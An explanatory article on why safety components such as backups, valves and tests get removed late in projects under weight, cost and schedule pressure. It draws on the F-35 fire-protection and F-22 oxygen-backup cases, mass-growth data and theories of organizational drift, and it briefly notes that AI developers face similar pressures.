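# Late removal of safety components under weight, cost and schedule pressure, in engineering and in AI development

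## What counts as late removal of a safety component?

Late removal of a safety component means removing a safeguard, such as a protective part or a backup, after it has become part of a product's agreed design, because the product is too heavy, too expensive or behind schedule. Builders of aircraft, spacecraft, cars and medical machines face this temptation, as do companies that train AI models. The AI companies' safeguards are mostly tests, filters and written commitments, so weight is not a reason to remove them.

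The F-35 fighter cools its electronics with a flammable liquid, and a two-pound valve was meant to shut off the flow if enemy fire broke a line. The program removed the valve and other fire protection in 2008 to save weight, according to *F-35 JSF*, a 2012 report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In the 2013 edition, DOT&E estimated that the valve could make the F-35 about 12 percent less vulnerable, averaged over all threats and versions of the aircraft.

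### The basic terms

A safeguard is a part, function, test or rule meant to prevent harm, or to limit it when something else fails. Examples include a smoke alarm and a rule that somebody stays in the kitchen while the fryer is on. Most safeguards do nothing visible on an ordinary day.

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, so that one failure does not stop the function. A bicycle with front and rear brakes has redundant brakes. James Albright, a pilot who writes about fault tolerance for other pilots, gives the more elaborate example of the Gulfstream G450 business jet. Four units supply its direct current, and a fifth, identical unit is in reserve. If one of the four fails, the fifth takes over automatically with no loss of capability, and the crew gets a notice.

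The standards body ASTM (2020) defines fault tolerance, which it calls "failure tolerance", as a system's ability to take a certain number of failures and still meet its safety objectives. A car with one spare wheel tolerates one puncture but not two. If a system tolerates no failures, a single failure is enough to lose the function. It therefore matters a good deal whether a project removes one of three backups or the only one.

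A component is a single point of failure if its failure alone can end a function. Albright's example is the tail of the DC-9 airliner and its successor, the MD-83. If the screw mechanism that set the angle of the horizontal stabilizer failed, only one nut kept the stabilizer from moving to a position that made the aircraft uncontrollable. The crew of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 did not know this and kept troubleshooting until the nut gave way.

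Some single points of failure are unavoidable, so a design with zero failure tolerance is not necessarily bad engineering. NASA exempts primary structure, the walls of pressure vessels and pressurized lines from its failure tolerance requirement if engineers control the danger through approved standards and margins. If backups cannot control some other potentially catastrophic hazard, the project needs the agreement of NASA's technical authorities.

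Counting backups can also mislead. On Aeroperú Flight 603, tape covered the static ports, the small openings through which an aircraft senses outside air pressure, which put both the airspeed and altitude readings in doubt. The pilots took comfort from the altitude their transponder was reporting, but it agreed with the altimeter only because both readings came from the same faulty system. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. A proposed US aviation rule in the Federal Register treats such failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. The same rule uses the term "latent failure" for a fault that neither the crew nor the mechanics can notice.

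Margin is the amount left before a project reaches a fixed limit. In November 2012, the F-35A, the version that takes off from ordinary runways, was 273 pounds under its weight limit. That was less than one percent of its weight, and DOT&E calculated that its weight could grow by only 0.42 percent a year. Projects also keep margins of money and time. *NASA* (2026), a yearly review of the space agency's large projects by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes reserves that the project manager controls and further reserves that headquarters may hold back.

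Design freeze is the point after which changing a part means redoing finished drawings, tools or tests. This point is harder to identify on a large project than on a small one, so auditors need a proxy for it. GAO's *Best Practices*, a 2002 comparison of weapons programs with commercial manufacturers, counts a design as stable once at least 90 percent of the engineering drawings are complete.

### The stages of a project, and what each leaves open

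The "agreed design" in the definition of late removal corresponds to what engineers call a baseline. NASA's *Exploration Systems Engineering* course materials define a baseline as a set of requirements, designs or documents that everyone has agreed to and that engineers may change only through formal approval. Every milestone review creates a new one. A removal is late if the component was already in the baseline, even if the launch is years away. Sketching a backup pump and dropping it the same week does not count as a removal in this sense, but dropping the pump a month after a review approved it is a late removal.

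According to GAO, a NASA project team first settles what the system has to do, and a requirements review then checks this against the mission's needs. Only documents exist at this stage, so almost anything is still cheap to change, including the number of engines, the weight limit and the number of failures the craft must survive.

By the preliminary design review, the team should have finished developing any new technology and have a first complete design. Engineers can still replace one kind of backup with another, or move neighboring parts to make room for a component, though this requires new analysis and some redrawing. Soon afterwards, senior officials decide whether the project goes ahead and fix its cost and schedule baselines. After that, if NASA's Administrator finds that development cost is likely to grow by 15 percent or more, or that a milestone is likely to slip by six months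 or more, the agency must report to Congress. If cost growth passes 30 percent, Congress must reauthorize the project for spending to continue beyond a set period.

The critical design review checks whether the design works as expected and is stable enough to build. NASA's *Project Phase C*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering guidance, puts this review before anyone starts to make the hardware or write the software under review. It also tells teams to track mass and cost closely in this phase, so that they notice growth while they can still correct it. After the review, the cheap changes are mostly those that affect one part but not its connections to other parts, such as using a different fastener.

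Assembly and testing come next. Procedures and some software settings are still easy to change at this stage, but hardware is harder because the team has to repeat tests that the old version had already passed. If the customer wants many copies, a production readiness review checks the plans, the factory and the staff. Once production is running, few changes are cheap, because even a small one can affect tools, supplier contracts and every unit already delivered.

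Jonette Stecklein, of NASA's Johnson Space Center, estimated how the cost of correcting a mistaken requirement rises over a project. If the correction costs 1 unit while the team is still working on requirements, it costs 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during manufacturing, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. Because these ranges are so wide, the upward trend is more reliable than any single number.

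Those figures are for repairing errors, though, not for leaving a part out. NASA's *Cost Effectiveness Considerations* says that the later a project drops something, the less money it saves. Design work may use only about 15 percent of a project's life-cycle cost while committing about 75 percent of it. NASA notes that the numbers vary between projects, but by the time a budget is in trouble, much of the money that a removal might have saved is already spent or committed. The weight saved does not depend on timing, since removing a two-pound valve saves two pounds at any stage.

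The stages also overlap in actual programs. The F-22 fighter held its design review in 1995 before most of its design was settled, with only 26 percent of its drawings released, as Graham Warwick reported from a GAO assessment. In 2012, the F-35 program was starting the fifth of its 11 initial production lots with about a third of its planned flight testing done, so a safety component removed then would have been removed during both testing and production.

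### Five situations that people confuse

People use "they removed the safety system" for several different events. A sprinkler system in an apartment building can stand for all of them:

- Removed from the agreed design: the approved plans include sprinklers, and the owner strikes them out when the budget runs over.
- Disabled in use: the sprinklers are in the ceiling, and the caretaker shuts off the water because of a leak.
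- Not carried over from an earlier model: the developer's previous buildings had sprinklers, and the plans for the new series start without them.
- Never fitted: neither this building nor the ones before it had sprinklers in the plans.
- A test that was cut: the sprinklers are in place, and nobody runs water through them because the tenants arrive on Monday.

Of the five events, only the owner's removal of sprinklers from approved plans is a late removal in the strict sense. The other four are comparisons and should be labeled as such, because they provide different evidence.

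A late removal involves two decisions about the same safeguard. Somebody first judged it worth its weight and cost, and somebody later judged that it was not, so an outsider can ask what changed in between. If the safeguard was never fitted, there may be no decision to examine. For example, Albright says the DC-9's stabilizer had a single point of failure from the start, and that the design passed to the MD-83 and then to the Boeing 717. A safeguard that an earlier model had but a new one lacks is an intermediate case. Its absence may be deliberate, or the new design may have made it unnecessary, and an outsider would have to find out which.

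When a safety component is disabled in use, the operator rather than the designer makes the decision. The change is often easy to reverse, and we learn little from it about how weight or cost pressure affected the design.

A cut test is harder to classify. A test is a safeguard under the definition above, but cutting it leaves the product unchanged. The project loses knowledge, because nobody finds out whether the untested sprinklers work. In 2009, tests of the system that keeps the F-35's fuel tanks from exploding showed that it could not keep the oxygen level low enough during some critical parts of a simulated mission, and the program had to redesign it. Without those tests, the aircraft would have flown with a system that provided only part of the intended protection.

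Real cases can be harder to classify than the sprinkler example. In its 2012 report, DOT&E wrote that the F-35 program had removed the coolant valve in 2008. In another report, from nearer the time of the decision, it wrote that a steering board had agreed to remove the shutoff fuses on certain fuel lines and to "defer consideration of installation" of the coolant valves. This was a late removal if the valve was in the approved design, but if the valve was an option that the program kept postponing, it belongs with the safeguards that were never fitted. The 2012 report describes the possible remedy as "reinstalling" the valve, which suggests a late removal, though the two accounts are not fully consistent.

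### Four facts to look for

For any case, it helps to establish which limit (weight, cost or schedule) was putting pressure on the project, what stage the project had reached, what reason someone recorded at the time, and what happened afterwards.

The limit may be on weight, cost or schedule, and often on more than one, since schedule time, as NASA puts it, "behaves like a kind of cost". The saving should be compared with the margin as well as with the whole product. TIME put the combined weight of the F-35's valves and fuses at 11 pounds, which is about 0.04% of an aircraft weighing some 29,000 pounds, but about 4% of the 273-pound margin that the F-35A had four years after the removal.

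The stage at which a team removes a safety component affects what alternatives it has. A team that drops a backup just after the preliminary design review could probably have saved the weight elsewhere, whereas a team in production may have few other parts it can remove without redesigning the parts around them. The stage matters more for judging how much to blame the people who decided than for judging whether the product was safe afterwards.

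A reason recorded at the time is better evidence than one given after an accident, when everyone involved has a motive to remember selectively. The F-35 has such a record, which shows that the steering board accepted the change as a trade to "balance weight, cost, and risk" and gives DOT&E's continuing concern about fires in the same paragraph. So the decision was made openly, and the people making it had seen a dissenting view or could have. Where no such record survives, a claim that weight or money was the motive is an inference and should be labelled as one.

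A late removal may be followed by an accident, a missed requirement, a decision to put the part back, or nothing. The F-35 missed a requirement, because its specification called for it to be less vulnerable than comparable older aircraft, and without the valve, the fuses and a fire suppression system, it no longer was. Tests and calculation showed this without the loss of an aircraft. An accident is evidence against a removal only if we can show that the missing safeguard would have prevented it or made it less severe. Years without an accident are weak evidence that the part was unnecessary, because a rare failure can take years to occur even when the backup was worth keeping.

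## Why are safety components removed late in a project?

A late removal usually starts with an ordinary forecasting error. Engineers have to estimate a vehicle's weight, cost and delivery date before they know the details, and the details nearly always add weight, cost or time. The limits stay the same, and by the time the excess is clear, most of the design is too expensive to change. Engineers then have to make the whole reduction in the parts they can still change, which often include safeguards.

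### How much weight projects gain

Weight engineers track the weight of the current design separately from the weight they expect to be added later. *Satellite Mass Growth* (MacKenzie and Burgess, 2016) describes the usual scheme. Basic mass is the weight of the most recent design. Engineers add a mass growth allowance for what they expect an immature design to gain, which gives the predicted mass, and then a margin for forgotten or changing requirements, which gives the allowable mass. The customer may keep a further reserve between the allowable mass and the final limit.

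The Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring for ANSI/AIAA S-120A-2015, Mass Properties Control for Space Systems* (2018) is the US Air Force's edition of an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) standard for tracking a spacecraft's mass. It recommends an allowance above 15% and a margin above 15% when a satellite project gets its go-ahead, so a satellite with a basic mass of 1,000 kg would need an allowable mass above 1,300 kg. The recommended total falls to 21% at the preliminary design review and 12% at the critical design review, since there should be fewer surprises left by then.

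Real projects often grow by more than this. In *Mass Properties*, part of a NASA evaluation of solar power satellites, Heineman and Livingston (1976) put the usual weight growth of aerospace vehicles at 5 to 50 percent. Aircraft averaged about 5 percent because their builders relied on established techniques. The Mercury capsule grew by about 30 percent, its successor Gemini by about 18 percent, and the Apollo command module, which needed new technology to return from deep space, by more than 50 percent. These figures measure growth from the weight in the original specification, so they leave out any earlier growth, which Heineman and Livingston thought was substantial in many cases.

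Later figures for spacecraft are not much better. Ten NASA missions launched between 2000 and 2007 ended up on average 43 percent heavier than estimated at the start of preliminary design (Freaner, Bitten and colleagues, 2008, *An Assessment of the Inherent Optimism in Early Conceptual Designs*). The common guideline was to hold 30 percent in reserve. The standard deviation was 19 percentage points, so individual projects could do far better or worse.

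Competition for contracts seems to add to the problem. MacKenzie and Burgess studied 21 American reconnaissance and defense satellite contracts going back to 1980. The AIAA allowance for weight growth in newly designed structures and mechanisms was 25 percent at the earliest stage. Using their model, they estimated actual growth at 46 percent when an existing contractor got a follow-on order without competition, and 89 percent when companies had competed for the work. They suggest that contractors with a follow-on order know the hardware better and have less reason to submit an unrealistically light design. They acknowledge that the comparison with the AIAA figure is a little unfair, because their totals include growth from changing requirements, which the allowance was not meant to cover.

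Reusing old equipment does not reliably prevent redesign or weight growth. Contractors planned to reuse 181 satellite boxes with no new design, but most needed changes, and most of the changed boxes got heavier.

Estimating high at the start can reduce the need for late weight cuts, but designers can use up whatever weight they are allowed. Some weight engineers have complained that their colleagues treat a margin as permission to add weight. In the mathematical model of *Hypothesis on Weight Growth During the Development Stage of Aircraft*, a high estimate makes later growth less likely but leaves the aircraft heavier than it had to be. If each new project bases its estimate on the growth in the last one, growth eventually approaches zero, but only because the excess weight is in the plan from the start. A project may therefore avoid late weight cuts simply by building a heavier vehicle.

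### When the growth becomes visible

The timing matters as much as the total. Satellite builders learn about a good part of the growth only after the reviews that are supposed to settle the design:

| Milestone | Recommended allowance plus margin (Space and Missile Systems Center) | Growth still to come, on the AIAA's notional schedule | Growth still to come, from 15 satellite programs (MacKenzie and Burgess) |
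|---|---|---|---|
| Go-ahead | over 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Preliminary design review | over 21% | 70% | 48% |
| Critical design review | over 12% | 40% | 25% |
| Launch | over 1% | 3% | 0% |

The ten NASA missions grew in much the same way. On average, their mass was 19 percent over the first estimate at the preliminary design review, 31 percent over at the critical design review and 43 percent over at launch. Suppose such a mission starts at 1,000 kg and its managers set a limit of 1,300 kg, as the guideline suggests. At the preliminary review it would be 110 kg under the limit, which looks comfortable. By the critical review, at about the time engineers finish the drawings, it would be 10 kg over, and it would gain another 120 kg before launch.

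The average does not describe any single mission. All ten missions flew, so each must have started with a higher limit, raised its limit or removed something along the way. The recorded growth was measured after any such cuts, so it probably understates the pressure on the designers.

Projects run out of money and time later than they run out of spare weight. Development cost on the same missions rose by an average of 76 percent over a baseline that already included reserves, and schedules grew by 36 percent, or about 16 months. Projects typically recognized most of this growth only after the critical design review. Freaner and colleagues suspect that some of the cost growth happens earlier but goes unnoticed. Either way, removals to save money or time will tend to come later than removals to save weight, and closer to the point where little except testing is left.

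Some projects go through periods without new cost growth or delays. GAO (2020) found that NASA's major projects had exceeded their baseline costs by about 31 percent, with an average launch delay of 12 months. But GAO (2024) found that 11 of the 16 projects in development had added no cost since the year before, and 13 had added no delay. Weight and cost overruns also don't necessarily occur together. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) lists a finding, from 30 missions and more than 100 instruments, that weight growth had little or no correlation with cost growth. A badly overweight project can therefore still have money, and may be able to pay for lighter parts.

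### How a 3% overrun becomes a 19% cut

Suppose a vehicle weighs 10,300 kg against a limit of 10,000 kg, which puts it 3 percent over. Suppose also that 85 percent of its weight is frozen because the factory has cut the metal for the frame, the engines are on order, and the landing gear tests are complete. The 300 kg has to come out of the remaining 1,545 kg, so the parts that can still change must lose about 19 percent of their weight.

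In general, the cut is the excess weight divided by the weight that engineers can still change. The excess is the same in every row below:

| Share of the vehicle frozen | Weight still open to change | Cut needed to remove 300 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,300 kg | 2.9% |
| 50% | 5,150 kg | 5.8% |
| 85% | 1,545 kg | 19.4% |
| 95% | 515 kg | 58.3% |

The calculation still understates the designers' difficulty, because some of the parts that are open to change will be ones the vehicle needs, such as batteries, or equipment that the customer has ordered by name. If these account for 900 of the 1,545 kg, the 300 kg must come out of the remaining 645 kg, which is a cut of 47 percent. Nobody can make a pump or a valve 47 percent lighter in a few weeks, but a team can leave some of the parts out altogether.

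Removing a part early also saves more weight than removing it late, because other parts can then be made lighter. If engineers drop a valve at the beginning, they can lighten its bracket, and then perhaps the wing, the engine and the fuel load. Aircraft designers use the term mass growth factor for the ratio of total weight saved to the weight of the part removed. Once the wing and engine are frozen, most of these further savings are no longer possible, and the team has to remove more parts to save the same weight. The Embry-Riddle aerospace textbook *Principles of Flight Vehicle Design* lists both weight growth and reliance on late fixes among the common ways designs fail.

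The same calculation applies to a schedule, except that none of the time already spent can be recovered. If a 60-month project is two months behind after 51 months, it has 11 months of work left and nine months to do it in. To finish on time, the team must shorten the remaining work, which is mostly tests, by about 18 percent.

Removal is not inevitable, because the limit itself may be negotiable. The US Air Force and the makers of the F-22 fighter agreed to let its empty weight rise by 610 kg, or 3 percent, to avoid pushing costs up, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 weight increase agreed*. The agreement included 225 kg for growth that nobody had identified yet. The fueled weight of STEREO, a pair of NASA spacecraft for observing the sun, grew from 211 kg in its 1997 concept to 630 kg at launch, and the project moved from a Taurus rocket to a larger Delta II. Its cost rose from an early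 estimate of $299 million to $551 million, though much besides the rocket also changed.

A team can also hold part of its weight allowance in reserve by giving designers a lower target. Encyclopedia Astronautica's *LM Weight* records that planners allowed 9,500 pounds for the Apollo command module but set a target of 8,500. The reserve was about 12 percent of the target, but the module eventually grew by more than 50 percent over its original specification.

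The part removed need not be a safeguard. Of the ten NASA missions, the asteroid probe Dawn lost two instruments during development, the cloud radar satellite CloudSat lost one, and the technology demonstrator EO-1 lost three planned technologies. These cuts reduced the science but presumably made nobody less safe. The frozen design explains why cuts fall heavily on a few parts. To explain why those parts are so often safeguards, we need to look at what the people choosing between the remaining parts can see.

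### Why safeguards are exposed

A vehicle can work on a normal day without its safeguards. If engineers remove the fuel pump, the engine stops and the first test reveals the mistake. If they remove the fire extinguisher, the engine runs as before and the vehicle is slightly faster, which makes the project's promised performance tests a little easier to pass.

Engineers can also remove many safeguards without much redesign. A line still works without its shutoff valve, and a backup computer duplicates one that remains. A wing spar, by contrast, holds up everything around it. A car's crumple zone is a safeguard too, but it is part of the body, so engineers can't remove it in the last month. This suggests that separate, bolted-on safeguards are most at risk, and that those built into the structure should survive even if they are heavier.

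The strongest pressure probably comes from the fact that decision-makers see the weight saving right away, while the safety benefit is only a probability. Suppose our overweight vehicle has a 20 kg fire extinguisher. Removing it eliminates one-fifteenth of the excess weight, and the saving appears in the next weight report. Suppose also that each vehicle has a 1 in 1,000 chance, over a 30-year life, of a fire that would destroy it without the extinguisher, and that the customer buys 100 vehicles. Removing the extinguishers then leads to an average loss of a tenth of a vehicle over the 30 years. A program manager who stays for the first four years of service has nearly a 99 percent chance of seeing no such loss.

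The removal may still be right. If each vehicle costs $50 million, the extinguisher saves an average of $50,000 per vehicle, leaving aside any people on board, and 20 kg of extra payload might be worth more than that. But the manager can be wrong by a wide margin in either direction and never find out. Someone is responsible for meeting a numerical weight target by a deadline, while often nobody is responsible for meeting a target for preventing fires.

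Many organizations have no written estimate of the probability of failure. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA's official policy before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 favored "engineering judgment" over "probability numbers", so the agency did not collect the statistical test and flight data needed to calculate them. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Engineers can measure a safeguard's weight to the gram, but when estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 1,000, almost any safeguard can look either essential or absurd.

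Hardly anybody counts removals, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence for this account. To measure weight growth, MacKenzie and Burgess needed boxes with weights from both the start and the end. They began with 1,218 and excluded 245 because the box or its group was not in both the first and the final configuration, and another 68 because the number per vehicle had changed. Some of the excluded boxes were surely additions or mergers, and some may have been removed backups. The method therefore leaves out the cases needed to determine whether safeguards are removed more often than other parts. NASA's *Reliable Method to Reason About Mass Growth* (2020) recommends that the agency maintain and expand a database of mass histories, which could settle the question if it included the purpose of each deleted part. For now, the claim that safeguards are especially likely to be removed rests on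 reasoning and individual cases.

### Four theories of how organizations come to accept a removal

Incentives can explain how a valve gets proposed for removal, but they do not fully explain why an organization with safety engineers and formal reviews approves the removal and then gets used to it. Four well-known accounts address this, and they predict removals at different times and for different reasons.

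Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, argue that past success leads managers to reduce safety factors. The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch, killing its seven astronauts, because hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Shuttles had flown 24 times before without losing a crew. When a design has a generous safety factor and nothing goes wrong, no one can tell from the results whether the factor was necessary or wasteful. Engineers' and managers' goals partly conflict, and managers, who are supposed to economize, tend to see waste. They trim the safety factor a little, and if the next flight succeeds, they have grounds for trimming it again. Starbuck and Milliken call this fine-tuning and expect it to continue until there is a serious failure.

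Managers who took 24 successful flights in a row as proof of a tiny risk concluded much more than the evidence supported. If each flight had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, there would still be a 79 percent chance of such a run. Even a risk of 12 percent per flight would produce that run about one time in twenty.

If the theory is right, removals should cluster on mature products after long runs of success and stop for a while after an accident. Some evidence from outside the shuttle program supports this. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organizations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, although later statistical work has raised doubts about the kind of regression behind such findings. The theory explains removals before a product enters service less well. The F-35 program removed its coolant valve in 2008, when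 the aircraft had no combat record. Either the managers drew confidence from older aircraft, or something other than success led to the removal.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, thought the cause was pressure to save money and effort. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he described an organization as moving within three boundaries. If it crosses the first, it goes bankrupt; if it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they can bear; and if it crosses the third, it has accidents. Managers push people away from bankruptcy, and people look for easier ways to do their work, so everyday practice drifts toward the accident boundary. People feel the pressure of the other two boundaries every week, but they may not know where the accident boundary is until they have crossed it.

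Rasmussen expected layered defenses to weaken over time wherever cost pressure dominates, because a missing layer has no visible effect while the other layers work. Each team makes a reasonable decision about its own layer without knowing what the other teams have decided, much as separate teams on the F-22 deleted one another's backups. Removals should therefore occur whenever pressure is high, including before the first flight, and be worst where responsibility is divided.

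Rasmussen drew on investigations of major accidents, including the Bhopal gas leak, the Chernobyl explosion and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. He argued that they resulted from a long migration toward the boundary of safe operation under commercial pressure, rather than from a coincidence of unrelated errors. The usual objection is that this boundary is a metaphor. Nobody can measure how far away it is, and after any accident people can say that the organization had drifted across it. The theory also has to account for industries that became safer under constant cost pressure, as commercial aviation did over several decades. Rasmussen allowed that safety efforts could push the other way, but then the prediction depends on which push is stronger, and the model gives no way to find out in advance.

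The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed the idea that NASA managers had knowingly traded safety for schedule. The official report on Challenger at first gave her the impression of "amoral, calculating managers", she told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, but in the National Archives she found that the investigators had misunderstood NASA's internal language. The agency had a clear decision procedure and followed it consistently. Engineers had no readings from the O-rings during a flight, so they could learn what had happened only after the vehicle returned.

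In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan described how NASA gradually came to accept a known flaw, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Engineers found damage in the shuttle's booster joints that the design did not allow, analyzed it, concluded that it was tolerable and recorded the conclusion. The next time, they treated similar damage as within experience and only had to decide whether slightly worse damage was tolerable. Each step had the proper signatures. In 1982, although no one had removed a part, NASA stopped classifying the joint as redundant because it could no longer count on the second O-ring as a backup. The shuttle kept flying under a waiver.

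Vaughan's account implies that when a safety component is removed late, the paperwork will be in order, the people who signed it will sincerely believe the product is safe, and the removal will become a precedent for the next one. This only partly fits the F-35, because a steering board that openly accepts a change as a trade between weight, cost and risk is still aware of the risk. Normalization would better describe the following years, as pilots and officials got used to an aircraft without the valve.

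Vaughan worked through one organization's original documents over many years, so her evidence is unusually deep, but it covers only that organization. When the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing, investigators found the same habit of treating damage that a shuttle had survived as reassuring evidence. The match is striking but not independent, because Vaughan worked on that investigation. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow criticized Vaughan for attributing to culture what he thought was a matter of power. On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. Perrow saw this as managers under pressure using their authority, and he thought that explaining it by shared beliefs tends to hide that.

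In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), industrial safety psychologist Erik Hollnagel argues that people constantly trade efficiency against thoroughness because they never have enough time and information for both. In his view, nothing has to decay or become normal before this happens. People skip a check because the thing looks fine, or because someone else has checked it or will do so later. Mostly this works, and no organization could function without it, but when it fails, managers who wanted speed ask why people weren't thorough.

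On this view, we should expect safeguards to disappear at any stage of a project, and checks and tests to go before hardware, because people can skip a check without a board's decision. We should also expect reviewers to cut corners. If three groups sign off on the removal of a backup, each may have relied on the other two to do the analysis, so the removal could be approved without one full review.

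Hollnagel supports the principle mainly with everyday examples and reinterpreted accidents. Its breadth is also a weakness, because it seems to fit any outcome. If a project skips a test and fails, it was not thorough enough, and if it runs every test and misses its launch date, it was not efficient enough. The principle also gives no rule for telling beforehand which shortcuts are dangerous.

### Where the theories disagree

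Researchers disagree mainly about whether anyone makes a mistake. Starbuck and Milliken think managers do, because they read too much into past success. Hollnagel thinks the shortcut before an accident is the same kind that worked many times before, so calling it an error is hindsight. Rasmussen argues that each decision-maker acts reasonably given what they can see, and that the fault lies in how their decisions combine. In Vaughan's account, engineers act reasonably by their group's standards, but those standards have shifted.

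The theories predict different evidence in a project's records. If past success led to the removal, the records should contain arguments from past performance, such as a statement that the backup has never operated. Under Rasmussen's theory, the removal should follow soon after a budget cut or a missed weight target, whatever the safety record was. If normalization led to it, the records should show a series of small approvals, each citing the one before. Under Hollnagel's theory, they should lack an analysis that several people assumed someone had done. A single removal can show more than one of these patterns, so the theories are compatible to that extent.

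Rasmussen's theory explains weight-driven removals before the first flight better than the other accounts do, because at that stage there is pressure but no record of success yet. The theory may not add much to the arithmetic of the frozen design, which predicts the same timing and, unlike the theory, can produce a number. The other accounts are more useful for explaining why a safeguard stays out after the pressure has eased. By then the vehicle has flown without it, its absence has been documented as acceptable, and restoring it would mean reopening a finished design.

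The conflict between safety and performance may also depend partly on the period considered. An extinguisher offers almost no benefit during a manager's four-year term, but over the fleet's 30-year life, a fire that grounds every vehicle for months can reduce performance far more than the extinguisher's 20 kg. An organization that judged its managers over the longer period might see less of a conflict, but it would have to wait a long time to evaluate them.

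All four theories draw most of their support from organizations that had accidents. Other organizations presumably trimmed safety factors, drifted, accepted odd readings and skipped checks without coming to harm, but few books cover them. To find out whether these habits lead to disaster or are common to every large project, someone would have to collect cases of safety components being removed, whether or not an accident followed.

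## What happened when the F-22 and F-35 lost protective equipment to save weight?

The F-22 and F-35 are American stealth fighters that lost protective equipment in efforts to save weight. The F-22 lost a backup oxygen supply, and the F-35 lost most of its equipment for stopping fires after a hit. F-22 pilots later reported breathing problems, and F-35 hardware burned when testers shot at it. The F-22's breathing problems are less closely connected to the removal than people often assume, and the connection between the F-35's removals and the fires varies by part.

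### How the F-22 makes oxygen

Fighters once carried liquid oxygen, which ground crews had to replenish. In the 1980s, designers began replacing it with oxygen generators that run on bleed air, which is hot compressed air drawn from the engine. The USAF Scientific Advisory Board's *Report on Aircraft Oxygen Generation* (2012) describes the F-22's system. Air leaves the ninth stage of the engine's compressor and passes through heat exchangers that bring it to a usable temperature. It then enters the generator, where three canisters hold zeolite, a porous material that traps nitrogen under pressure. The remaining oxygen-rich gas flows toward the pilot.

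When the generator lowers the pressure in a canister, the nitrogen escapes overboard and the canister is ready for more air. The canisters alternate, so the flow of breathing gas is continuous. This gas can reach 93 or 94 percent oxygen, and the generator adjusts the timing of the cycle to the altitude. A breathing valve at the end of the line sets the pressure in the pilot's mask and also feeds the vest that helps the pilot withstand hard turns.

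The pilot's breathing gas depends on engine air, so it stops if the system that cools and distributes that air shuts down. The original design therefore included a standby oxygen system that recharged itself in flight, and the ejection seat carried a bottle of emergency oxygen. The advisory board examined other aircraft with oxygen generators, and all of them had either a backup supply or a reservoir of breathing gas to cover an interruption.

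### Two teams and two canceled backups

As the F-22 entered full development, it was too heavy to meet some of its main performance requirements. The program office had divided the design work among "integrated product teams", which had broad authority over their parts of the aircraft. In April 1992, the life support team recommended deleting the standby oxygen system to save about 15 pounds. The team expected the oxygen generator to shut down rarely and considered the oxygen bottle on the ejection seat an adequate backup.

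The USAF Scientific Advisory Board understood that the team was also counting on a bypass that the environmental control team was designing. The bypass would route engine air around the air cycle machine, a refrigeration unit in the cooling system, so that air would still reach the oxygen generator after a cooling failure. The environmental control team later decided not to install it. The board concluded that the teams had made interdependent decisions without enough coordination.

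If cooling failed, the bypass would have kept the generator running, and the standby system would have supplied the pilot with oxygen if the generator stopped. With both gone, the pilot had to start the emergency bottle by hand. Cooling shutdowns were also more frequent than the designers had expected, which undermined the other half of the life support team's reasoning.

In 1991, a joint government and contractor team classed the pilot's oxygen supply as a safety critical function because losing it could kill the pilot. For equipment, however, the team reserved the "safety critical" label for items whose failure alone could cause a death or the loss of the aircraft. The generator, the standby system and the bottle backed one another up, so the team gave all three the lower label of "safety significant". According to the advisory board, the lower label profoundly affected how much priority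 and oversight the generator received.

Deleting the standby system cut the generator's backups from two to one. The generator could keep its lower label under the same rule because it still formally had one backup. The rule did not distinguish between a backup that started automatically and one that a pilot already short of oxygen had to activate.

The F-22 program was also short of money. A law for fiscal year 1998 capped development at $18.688 billion and production at $43.34 billion. The program office shrank from 350 authorized positions in 1992 to 180 two decades later. In 1994, before the F-22's development flights, the Air Force disbanded the office that studied how pilots and equipment work together. To save money, the program left the cooling and oxygen systems out of its main ground simulator, so nobody modeled the whole air path from engine to mask.

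Most of these cuts came after 1992, too late to have caused the life support team to delete the standby system, but they may be why nobody reconsidered the deletion once the bypass was gone. The weight limit also wasn't fixed, since the Air Force accepted an increase of 610 kg, about 90 times the weight of the standby system. Other equipment also needed part of that allowance, but the standby system would have used only 15 pounds of it.

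### The bottle as a backup

An emergency oxygen bottle is mainly meant to let a pilot breathe after ejecting. As the F-22's only backup, it also had to work for a pilot who was still flying the aircraft and might already be confused. The USAF Scientific Advisory Board found that the activation ring was small and hard to pull, that activation took two separate steps, and that winter gloves and clothing made it harder. Pilots got little indication that they had activated the bottle, and it lasted only 5 to 20 minutes.

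Recordings from two F-22 flights in late 2011 illustrate this last limitation. The pilots wore pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through a fingertip. On the first flight, the pilot's blood oxygen fell during the climb and recovered soon after he started the emergency bottle. It fell again when the bottle ran out, and recovered once he had landed and was breathing cockpit air. The second recording was similar.

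The warning light was also slow, coming on only after the oxygen level had been too low for 12 seconds. When the pilot on one flight climbed from 45,000 to 55,000 feet and cut back the throttle, the air pressure feeding the oxygen generator fell and oxygen was lost for 18 seconds. If the full delay applied, the light came on with only 6 seconds of the interruption left. The warning threshold was too low for a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet. A pilot would then need 55 percent oxygen, but the light would stay off down to 45 percent. No F-22 had suffered such a loss of pressure in service.

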